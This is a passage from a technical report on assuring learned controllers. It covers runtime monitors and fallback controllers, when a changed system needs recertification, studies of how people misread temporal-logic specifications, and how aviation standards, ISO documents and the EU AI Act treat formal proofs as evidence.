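- no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set limit.

If all three hold, any obstacle that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps must be farther away than the stopping distance. The monitor doesn't need a model of what snow looks like. If the controller mistakenly removes a real obstacle, it leaves a gap in the points, and the check fails.

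The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an SMT solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points. They also tested the system on a one-tenth-scale car. With confetti representing snow, the monitor accepted the evidence when the lane was clear. When they changed the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables representing fallen branches, the monitor rejected the evidence and blocked the action. These tests show that the design works but do not measure how often it fails.

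A tall, thin pole can fit between the sensor's points, and the monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock. The sensor, the brakes and the low-level control remain in the trusted base. The stopping distance also comes from a model of the plant. Jackson and colleagues used a fixed value for the car's maximum speed, but the distance also depends on road friction. If friction falls to a quarter of its assumed value, the stopping distance quadruples, and the monitor will approve actions it should block.

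Blocking an action is safe only if there is a safe alternative. Emergency braking on a motorway because of a software fault can cause an accident, and in certified control any bug that keeps the controller from assembling good evidence triggers such braking. The usual solution is the Simplex architecture, in which a simpler, carefully verified controller takes over while the system can still recover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) also places such a fallback in the bottom layer of its proposed design.

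The backup controller's certificate must account for the fault that triggered the switch. In the small system, a backup that commands u = −3x through the worn actuator delivers −2.7x, which is enough to bring back any state below 1.3. A monitor that switches to it at 0.9 is well within that range. A backup with the original gain of 2 would fail from 0.9 in the same way as the main controller.

### When a change requires a new certificate

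A certificate applies to one closed loop, or to the family of closed loops within its stated bounds. A changed system needs new certification work if it no longer belongs to that family.

| Change | What engineers need to do |
|---|---|
| A plant parameter moves but stays within the stated bounds | Confirm by measurement that it is within them |
| A plant parameter leaves the bounds | Recheck the certificate with wider bounds |
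| Retraining, compression or rounding changes the network | Recheck with the new weights, unless the margin provably covers the change |
| A new sensor, delay or control period | Write down the new closed loop and recheck |
| A larger operating region | Check the added part, and that the system can't leave the larger region |
| Any relevant change under a statistical guarantee | Collect new runs |

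A recheck with the old V often succeeds. If retraining changes the small controller's weight from −2 to −1.99, the command at x = 0.9 changes by 0.009. The published margin covers changes of only 0.002, so it can't show whether the guarantee still holds, but a new check of V' passes easily. With a weight of −1.8, the check fails. The system then diverges when it starts at x = 0.9, so no other V can prove the claim, and engineers have to shrink the region or retrain the controller. If a simulation from the failing state had converged, a different V might have worked.

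Statistical guarantees have no equivalent of rechecking the old V. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers. They point out that any change to the code invalidates that evidence. A manufacturer that releases monthly updates would have to cover the whole distance within each month.

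Zheng and colleagues recommend version control for the specifications that connect a learned component to the rest of the system, together with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. A certificate needs to be versioned in the same way. If it also gives a permitted range for each plant parameter, a technician who replaces an actuator can measure the new actuator's gain and check whether the certificate still applies.

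## How engineers read formal guarantees

A technician measuring a new actuator must read the limits in a certificate correctly to use them. The closest experiments on this question are about specifications, the formal statements of what a system must do. A verifier proves or refutes the property it is given, so a person has to judge whether that property is the one the user wants.

### Judging a specification

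Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this judgement with signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating when a signal must meet a condition. Its operator G means "at all times in this interval" and F means "at some time in this interval". For the small system one could write

G[0, 4] (|x| ≤ 0.9) and F[0, 4] (|x| ≤ 0.1).

This allows a state that reaches 0.05 at time 2 and is back at 0.8 at time 4. A hurried reader might mistake it for a requirement to settle near the target.

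The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and from formal-methods research groups. Each judged 30 specifications for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it won the game. If participants judged it invalid, they had to say whether no plan could satisfy it or some plan that satisfied it could lose. They saw the specifications as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

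Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants preferred the English text, but neither the format nor the length of a specification significantly affected accuracy.

Participants usually judged a specification valid, even when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. In a safety review, this mistake would mean approving a specification that permits an accident.

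Scores rose with self-reported familiarity with formal methods, but the rank correlation was only 0.28. The 13 participants who reported the most familiarity were very confident whether their answers were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Vinter and others on readers of the specification language Z, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did.

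Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures directly to real robots. Their participants were new to the task, whereas engineers usually know their own system. But the specifications had at most 49 symbols, and Siu told MIT News that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

### Practice and examples

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether working through examples helps. Its 55 participants each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A control group only judged the specifications. The other two groups first had to draw trajectories that satisfied the specification, either three winning ones before answering "valid" or one losing one before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any trajectory that broke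 the specification.

The control group scored 62%, the group without feedback 66% and the group with feedback 67%. These differences in accuracy were not significant, but with roughly 15 people per group after exclusions, the experiment could easily have missed an improvement of ten points. Drawing trajectories took about twice as long. Confidence again did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

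Three winning trajectories don't show that every trajectory wins, just as a thousand clean runs don't prove stability. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and looking for any way it could get caught, much as a verifier searches for counterexamples.

Software can also choose the examples. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a tool that starts from several candidate formulas and finds concrete behaviours that some candidates allow and others forbid. The user judges which behaviours are acceptable, and PICK eliminates candidates that conflict with the answers.

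A study tested PICK on access-control policies, with 50 people per group. On one policy, people who chose directly from the candidates were right 40% of the time, compared with 66% for PICK users who also saw the candidates and 70% for PICK users who didn't. Gains on the other two policies were smaller and mostly not significant.

On problems in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has similar operators but no numerical time intervals, novices using PICK got 56% of the answers right. Trained people in two earlier studies by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) and *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, got 43% to 44%. This comparison favours PICK, because the trained people had to write a formula themselves, while PICK's candidates always included a correct one. Most of the novices' advantage came from one of the three problems.

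A known mistake in reading linear temporal logic (LTL) is to assume that a condition applies at all times even though the formula has no "always" operator (G). Without G, |x| ≤ 0.9 restricts only the starting state.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) is more encouraging. People with no training in logic used an interface to search for an agent's behaviour with temporal-logic queries, and they mostly understood the results. However, finding one example is easier than judging every behaviour a formula allows, and some participants ignored the constraints on the agent's path.

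### What practitioners report

Surveys of practitioners mostly ask why people don't use formal methods rather than how well they understand the results. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018) collected 216 online responses from researchers and practitioners for *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*. Respondents generally considered the methods useful but hard to use, and the main obstacles were scalability, skills and education. These findings closely match those of Austin and Parkin, who received 111 responses from a sample of 444 people in the early 1990s.

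The obstacles have changed little since then. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (2026) cites expert surveys in which the top barriers included engineers' lack of training, the limitations of academic tools, poor integration with industrial design and a steep learning curve.

Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, contacted 56 people who prove software correct, most of them found through professional contacts and referrals. They interviewed 30 and analysed 29 of the interviews. Ten interviewees raised the balance of costs and benefits as a barrier, and 11 considered verification feasible only when the requirements are well defined. Six said it was difficult to persuade non-experts of its value. One said that "we need to give better arguments" that proofs are better than tests.

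These samples overrepresent people who already use formal methods. Of Brugger and colleagues' 30 interviewees, 17 help develop the tools they use and only nine worked in industry, although most interviews covered industrial projects. *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (2025) describes a survey sent directly to 85 people, including 15 students and 26 contributors to the Dafny language. The researchers also shared it on social media and a mailing list, so the response rate is unknown. These studies are unlikely to include engineers who misread a certificate without noticing, and those engineers couldn't report the mistake anyway.

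In the interview study *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 12 participants (63%) found methods for assessing confidence in safety arguments inaccessible, partly because of unfamiliar mathematical notation. There is even less evidence about regulators. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (2014) proposed experiments on whether regulators can compare the strength of different arguments for the same conclusion. Its authors knew of no earlier study that had targeted regulators, and they doubted that enough regulators would take part.

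### Reading a statistical guarantee

Coverage in conformal prediction is only an average, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) reports that applied papers occasionally misinterpret it as a "personalized" or "individualized" measure of uncertainty. Nobody has measured how common this mistake is among engineers.

Readers could also forget that a particular predictor may fall short of the average. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives an example with 100 calibration points in which a considerable share do.

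People may still benefit from a guarantee that they don't fully understand. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which participants received no help, a fixed number of likely answers, or a conformal set whose size varied with the uncertainty. The fixed-size and conformal sets contained the right answer equally often. The conformal sets improved decisions, but the experiment didn't test whether participants understood the guarantee.

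### Measured and likely misreadings

The table separates the misreadings that researchers have observed from those that are only plausible.

| Misreading | Example in the small system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A specification that allows failure is safe | "Reaches 0.1" taken as "stays within 0.1" | Measured for STL in a game |
| A condition without "always" applies at all times | \|x\| ≤ 0.9 taken as a limit on the whole run | Measured for LTL |
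| An average guarantee covers each case | A 0.3% failure bound applied to a start at 1.0005 | Found in published papers, frequency unknown |
| A proof about the model is a proof about the machine | Relying on the certificate with a worn actuator | Inferred |
| The certified region includes all states | Starting at 1.01 | Inferred |
| "Verified" means "tested by others" | Assuming that another team ran trials | Inferred |

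Some indirect evidence supports the inferred misreadings. Participants who ignored constraints in their queries might also overlook the region a certificate covers. "Verified" is ambiguous even among engineers, since Hurley and colleagues note that verification can involve sampling and simulation as well as mathematical proof. A reader used to test reports could assume that someone had run the machine, when one program had only accepted a formula. A manager who has been told that proofs are better than tests may cancel the test that would have revealed the worn actuator.

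### A plain statement for the small system

A statement for someone who will use the small controller could read:

For the equation x' = x + x³ + u with the controller u = −2x, a short hand calculation proves that a state starting within 0.9 of the target will come within 0.1 of it in at most 211 units of time and then stay within 0.1. The guarantee does not cover a start at 1.01, from which the state can run away. It applies to a machine only if the machine's actual rate of change never differs from the equation by more than 0.08, whether because of wind, sensor errors, delays or a weak actuator. It is also void if something pushes the state beyond 0.9 or if anyone changes the controller without repeating the check. No other group has checked the proof, and nobody has tested the controller on a machine.

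The original certificate assumed no disturbance, but its bound on V' still holds with a disturbance of 0.08. The pull towards the target is weakest at |x| = 0.1, where it is 0.099. Subtracting 0.08 leaves 0.019, so V' is at most −2 × 0.1 × 0.019 = −0.0038, the same bound as before. Everywhere else in the region both |x| and the pull are larger, so V falls faster. The time limit of 211 therefore still holds.

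The same proof could be summarized as "The controller is formally verified." Someone who read only that summary might use an actuator that delivers 90% of each command and start the system at 0.9, where the state diverges. The longer statement lets an engineer rule this out in advance, because the actuator's shortfall at that point is 0.18, which exceeds the limit of 0.08. Like the earlier disturbance bound, this limit also excludes some actuators for which the certificate could still hold.

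The statement includes the start at 1.01 because a concrete failure may be easier to grasp than a boundary. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs alongside specifications, and Prasad and colleagues' results with concrete behaviours also suggest that examples help. Neither group tested statements like this one.

### Wording and engineering decisions

None of these studies shows that better wording leads to better engineering decisions. The experiments on temporal logic measured whether people understood or chose the right formula, not whether they would have deployed a controller. The surveys recorded opinions and experiences. The conformal-set experiment measured decisions, but it varied the information people received, not how a guarantee was described.

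A longer statement could even do harm, since engineers might skip it or trust the controller more because the document looks thorough. Prasad and colleagues warn that people asked to approve complex, abstract statements tend to do so without real scrutiny, as already happens with security and medical alerts.

A direct test would randomly give engineers either the bare sentence or the full statement, then ask them to approve or reject ten proposed uses of the controller. The researchers could calculate the outcome of each use, so they would know the right answers. If scores varied as much as in Hurley and colleagues' experiment, about 36 engineers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point improvement. Some of the uses would have to be safe, because otherwise engineers who were merely frightened into rejecting everything would get a perfect score.

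## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

An assessor deciding whether to approve a machine receives a certificate along with hazard analyses, test reports and maintenance plans. Each industry's rules determine whether the certificate can replace any of these other documents. Civil aviation has the most detailed rules, including a procedure for accepting proofs about software.

### Proofs in place of tests

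Most airborne software follows DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, its European counterpart, publishes the same text as ED-12C. Engineers assign the software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). The level determines how many objectives their evidence must meet, with 71 at level A, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E.

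Developers break the system's requirements down in stages until they are detailed enough to program from, and record which code implements which requirement. They derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests execute. If the tests never run some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

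A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace reviews and some of the tests with formal analysis. They must write the property in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, justify that their method never declares a property true when it may be false, and state and justify every assumption. Fewer tests give less information about coverage, so developers must show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing beyond them. They must still run some tests on the actual flight computer. Airbus had replaced unit tests with proofs for part of the A380's software before DO-333 existed.

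DO-333 is about whether software meets its requirements, whereas a Lyapunov certificate is about the software and the plant together. Dividing the proof, as in the earlier example with a theorem prover and a network verifier, solves this problem. For the small system with x between 0.1 and 0.9, V' is negative exactly when

u < −(x + x³).

System engineers can make this inequality, and its mirror image for negative x, a requirement on the controller. Software engineers can then prove it without considering the plant, because −2x is less than −x − x³ for x between 0 and 1. The system engineers, who validate requirements under a separate standard, still have to check whether x + x³ describes the machine.

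The proof usually comes from a program, and DO-330 describes how to qualify such tools. A tool needs qualification if developers rely on its output without checking it. DO-178C decides how strict the qualification must be, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5:

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
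| Checks software, and its result also justifies skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks software, and replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A network verifier belongs in one of the last two rows. At TQL-5, developers specify what the tool must do in their project and test that it does so, without examining how its makers built it. A verifier can meet these requirements fairly easily. The planted counterexamples of SoundnessBench would make good qualification tests, but verifiers with large artificial faults passed them. The tests would also have to cover any software the verifier depends on, such as the commercial solver Gurobi, which Ladner and colleagues list as a requirement of α,β-CROWN for certain benchmarks.

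In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies the same principle to AI-based tools, which may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified. If a verifier produced proofs that a separate program checked, developers might therefore have to qualify only the checking program.

### A design that nobody can trace

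The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) notes that conventional methods assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. Nobody can do this for a trained network. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the US body SAE International is writing a standard for machine learning in aviation. The committee's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the same problem. The machine develops the low-level design, and engineers can't trace that design directly to functional needs.

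Suppose the weight file of the small controller contains −1.8 instead of −2. The low-level requirement is that the code computes the network in the file. Two tests, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, together execute every statement and put each unit in both of its modes. Both pass because the code correctly returns −1.8x, but the plant's state diverges when it starts at x = 0.9. The tests only compare the code with the file, so they can't detect an error in the file.

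A reviewer could spot this error because the requirement on u implies a gain above 1.81. But the spacecraft controller has roughly 560 weights and biases, and no reviewer could say what each one is for. Its 40 ReLU units have up to 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) combinations of modes, so testing every combination is impossible.

A certificate supplies part of the missing link by proving that all the weights together meet a functional requirement at every state in the region, though it doesn't explain any individual weight. The gap remains for requirements outside the certificate. For example, the controller might switch its command back and forth so rapidly that it wears out the actuator, even while V decreases as the certificate requires.

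### What aviation's new guidance covers

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA's "learning assurance" adds a second V, which makes a W. Developers specify and collect the data, train the model and verify it, then convert it into the version that will run on the aircraft and verify that version too. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* uses this W-shaped process as its reference. EASA describes MLEAP, a two-year project by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, as a search for concrete means of compliance, so the details were still unsettled. In this process, a certificate for the trained weights covers only the first verification. The second needs a new check, or a margin large enough to cover any changes the conversion introduces.

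EASA also states that the behaviour of a model "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". This is too strong for a certified property, because a certificate can be checked without examining the training. The data and learning process are often the only evidence for behaviour the certificate doesn't cover.

The guidance covers repeated training under the heading of stability. EASA's Concept Paper, its main guidance document on machine learning, distinguishes the stability of the learning algorithm, which is how much the model changes when the training data or random start changes, from that of the trained model, which is how much the output changes when the input does. Some of Ledesma Martin and Pauli's pendulum controllers would do badly on the first measure, because their certified regions varied so much between seeds. However, an approval applies to one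 frozen model. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or neither.

By October 2026, no aviation authority had adopted a complete set of rules for machine learning from these efforts.

| Document | Status | Relevance to learned controllers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 as guidance | AI that assists people, or acts under their oversight |
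| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Published in June 2026, comments closed on 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning and operation with little or no human intervention |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | General specifications for AI trustworthiness |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Supervised learning before deployment, up to level C |
| FAA roadmap | Version I, a plan | Principles for developing assurance methods |

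Proposed Issue 3 of EASA's Concept Paper (EASA, 2026) completes the planned technical scope but is still a proposal. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the NPA's requirements as technology-independent, so they are unlikely to prescribe proofs or rule them out. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal would follow. EASA is moving towards requirements for particular domains.

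The first SAE ballot on ED-324 produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee still hoped to publish the standard by June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 as the target.

The standard's first issue covers only supervised learning, so it will exclude most of the controllers discussed in earlier sections. The spacecraft controller, for example, was trained with reinforcement learning. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue, and EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of the gaps in June 2027. Developers also can't use the standard if the safety assessment assigns a level above C, which would rule out flight controls whose failure could cause a crash.

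This restriction excludes the applications where proofs would be most valuable. Aviation rules aim for at most about one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours, and one major failure condition in 100,000. Authorities do not apply these rates to software directly, but the rates can be used to estimate how much testing a purely statistical argument would take. For the major failures of level C, 95% confidence requires about 300,000 hours without a failure, which a thousand simulators running in real time could complete in less than two weeks. For the catastrophic failures of level A, the same simulators would need about 340 years. A developer could therefore manage without a certificate at level C, but would almost certainly need some kind of proof at level A.

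The FAA roadmap is at an earlier stage. It states that "the industry lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI" and proposes starting with low-risk applications. It also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps adapting in operation. Certificates suit learned AI much better, because a controller that kept adapting would need a new check after every update unless its certificate covered all the weights it might reach.

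*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also concludes that aviation needs new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It was published in June 2026, but its research ended in September 2024.

### Formal methods in an industrial project

The most relevant industrial case study is ForMuLA, a joint project of EASA and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace. In *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), they applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, checking the network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. One natural requirement for such a network is monotonicity, which means signs of greater wear must never increase the predicted life. A verifier can prove this for a whole range of sensor readings, while a test only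 compares individual pairs.

The project's main result is that formal methods can help meet several of the Concept Paper's key certification objectives. But ground crews use the bearings network's estimates to plan maintenance, so the network isn't a controller, and there is no closed loop and no plant equation to validate. EASA and Collins also concluded that the tools had to scale better before people could apply them to larger models.

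Collins has continued this work. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a way to bound a network's error on inputs it has never seen. The method aims for a mathematical guarantee, whereas developers usually derive such a bound from samples, with a stated confidence. Kirov's 2026 keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, still asked what the barriers to certification are and how the industry might overcome them.

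None of these documents reports that an authority has approved a learned controller on the basis of formal evidence. The nearest precedents are ACAS X, the current standard for collision avoidance, and an AI-based traffic detector. The FAA roadmap mentions ACAS X, whose weighted risk models came from machine learning, but cites no formal proof as grounds for accepting them. The traffic detector finds other aircraft but does not steer. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* quotes EASA's AI programme manager as saying that it might receive certification early in 2026.

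### Road vehicles and machinery

The main standards for automated road vehicles require an argument but let the manufacturer choose most of the evidence. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires an independent assessment and a safety case that addresses many listed hazards and questions. A certificate could serve as evidence, but UL 4600 doesn't specify how much testing it would replace.

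ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends two older road-vehicle standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, for example when a camera fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog. A learned controller that diverges from x = 1.01 has the kind of problem ISO 21448 covers, because it is working as trained. ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for an assurance argument. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

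The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards are sufficient for the first class. The second needs additional methods, which are known, and no satisfactory methods are known yet for the third. A certificate is the kind of additional method that could place a small network in the second class. The report sets no requirements. A technical specification that would set them, TS 22440, was still in preparation in 2025. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, but it covers only the network, not the closed loop.

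The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. This wording fits continually learning systems better than frozen networks, so people may dispute whether it covers certified controllers. The regulation also states that a self-evolving control system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. A barrier function can express this limit almost exactly, with the edge of the movement space as its zero level. Manufacturers must also ensure that each uploaded version of the safety software can be traced for five years after its upload.

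### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU AI Act places its strictest technical requirements on high-risk systems. Providers must document the design, training method, data and validation procedures, and include test reports that the responsible people have signed and dated. The system must also be appropriately accurate and robust, and withstand errors and faults as far as possible. The Act does not require a formal proof or give one special status. It leaves most of the technical details to harmonised standards, many of which are unfinished.

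These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, moved them to two later dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that are safety components of products under EU sectoral legislation.

*EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026) reports that Parliament approved both dates on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that the Council adopted the law on 29 June. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Omnibus became applicable on 27 July and that one reason for the delay was to allow time for the harmonised standards.

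A learned controller that acts as a safety component in an electricity grid would fall under the first date, and one in a medical device under the second. The Act applies to aircraft and motor vehicles mainly through their own sector's legislation, which is why EASA is writing its own specifications. McGinley adds that the Omnibus carves out machinery, so learned controllers in industrial machines will probably have to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements instead.

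According to Mondaq, the high-risk rules apply to systems already in service before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Retraining an old controller could therefore bring it under these rules. For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment. A proof that covers a stated range of weights would document such a plan precisely. For example, every weight between −1.9 and −2.1 in the small controller satisfies V' < 0 throughout the certified region.

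### One certificate in an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a claim about the real product and breaks it down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. It also explains why the smaller claims are sufficient and in what context they apply. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a machine with the small controller never moves more than 0.9 from its target in normal use. The case might look like this:

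| Claim | Evidence | What the certificate contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 is a safe limit | Hazard analysis | Nothing |
| Every trajectory of the model that starts within 0.9 stays there | V, its inequality and Lyapunov's theorem | The proof |
| The check of the inequality is correct | Hand calculation, checked proof or independent tool | A record that others can recheck |
| The machine's rate of change stays within 0.08 of the equation | Measurements over the whole range, including wear and delays | The figure of 0.08 |
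| The machine starts within 0.9, and nothing pushes it out | Operating procedures, physical stops, monitoring | The figure of 0.9 |
| The installed controller is the certified one, and remains so | File comparison, conversion tests, rules for retraining and repair | The weights to compare with |

The certificate fully supports only the second claim, but engineers can use its figures to decide what to measure for some of the others. Without the figure of 0.08, a test team could record the machine's behaviour for months and still not know whether the model was good enough.

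*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023), an FAA-sponsored report that does not represent FAA policy, takes a similar approach using three "overarching properties". Intent means the specified behaviour is what the users need, correctness means the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions, and innocuity means anything the system does beyond its specification is harmless. The certificate mainly supports correctness. A controller that wears out its actuator by switching too often would lack innocuity, but the table above would not show this problem because none of the six claims covers it.

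### How much a certificate could shorten approval

One argument for using certificates to shorten approval is precedent. DO-333 already allows proofs to replace some tests, and ForMuLA connected formal methods to specific EASA objectives. The greatest saving would probably come after the first approval, since a retrained controller may need only a recheck of its certificate. The manufacturer would still have to document the new training data and repeat some hardware tests.

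The opposing position is that a certificate provides only a small part of the evidence an assessor asks for. Zheng and colleagues argue that verified properties of a model provide practical assurance only when someone connects them to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about its environment. EASA suggests 15 questions that authorities could ask applicants. A certificate directly addresses one, on how developers verified the model's performance and robustness, and only for the certified property. It helps with perhaps three others, such as the boundaries of the operating domain. It provides no evidence on how people selected the data, whether the human role is realistic, or who is responsible for an automated action.

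A rough calculation shows how both positions can be right. Suppose an assessor thinks that each of the other five claims in the table has a 1% chance of being false, and that simulations alone leave a 20% chance that the second claim is false. The chance that at least one of the six is false is then at most 25%. A certificate might reduce the 20% to almost nothing, which would lower this bound to about 5%. To lower it further, the manufacturer would have to measure the machine more carefully or control changes more strictly, because a better proof of the second claim would not reduce the doubt about the other five.

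Manufacturers can also put a learned controller behind a runtime monitor and a conventional backup. If these two can keep the machine safe whatever the network does, the assessor needs much less evidence about the network. The 2026 report on safety-critical airborne systems examines this approach as a way to reduce risk. The approach moves most of the burden of proof to the monitor and the backup, which engineers can design and trace in the usual way. The backup still needs a proven region of attraction to set when the monitor switches to it, but for a simple controller with few state variables, that certificate is much easier to produce and explain to an assessor.
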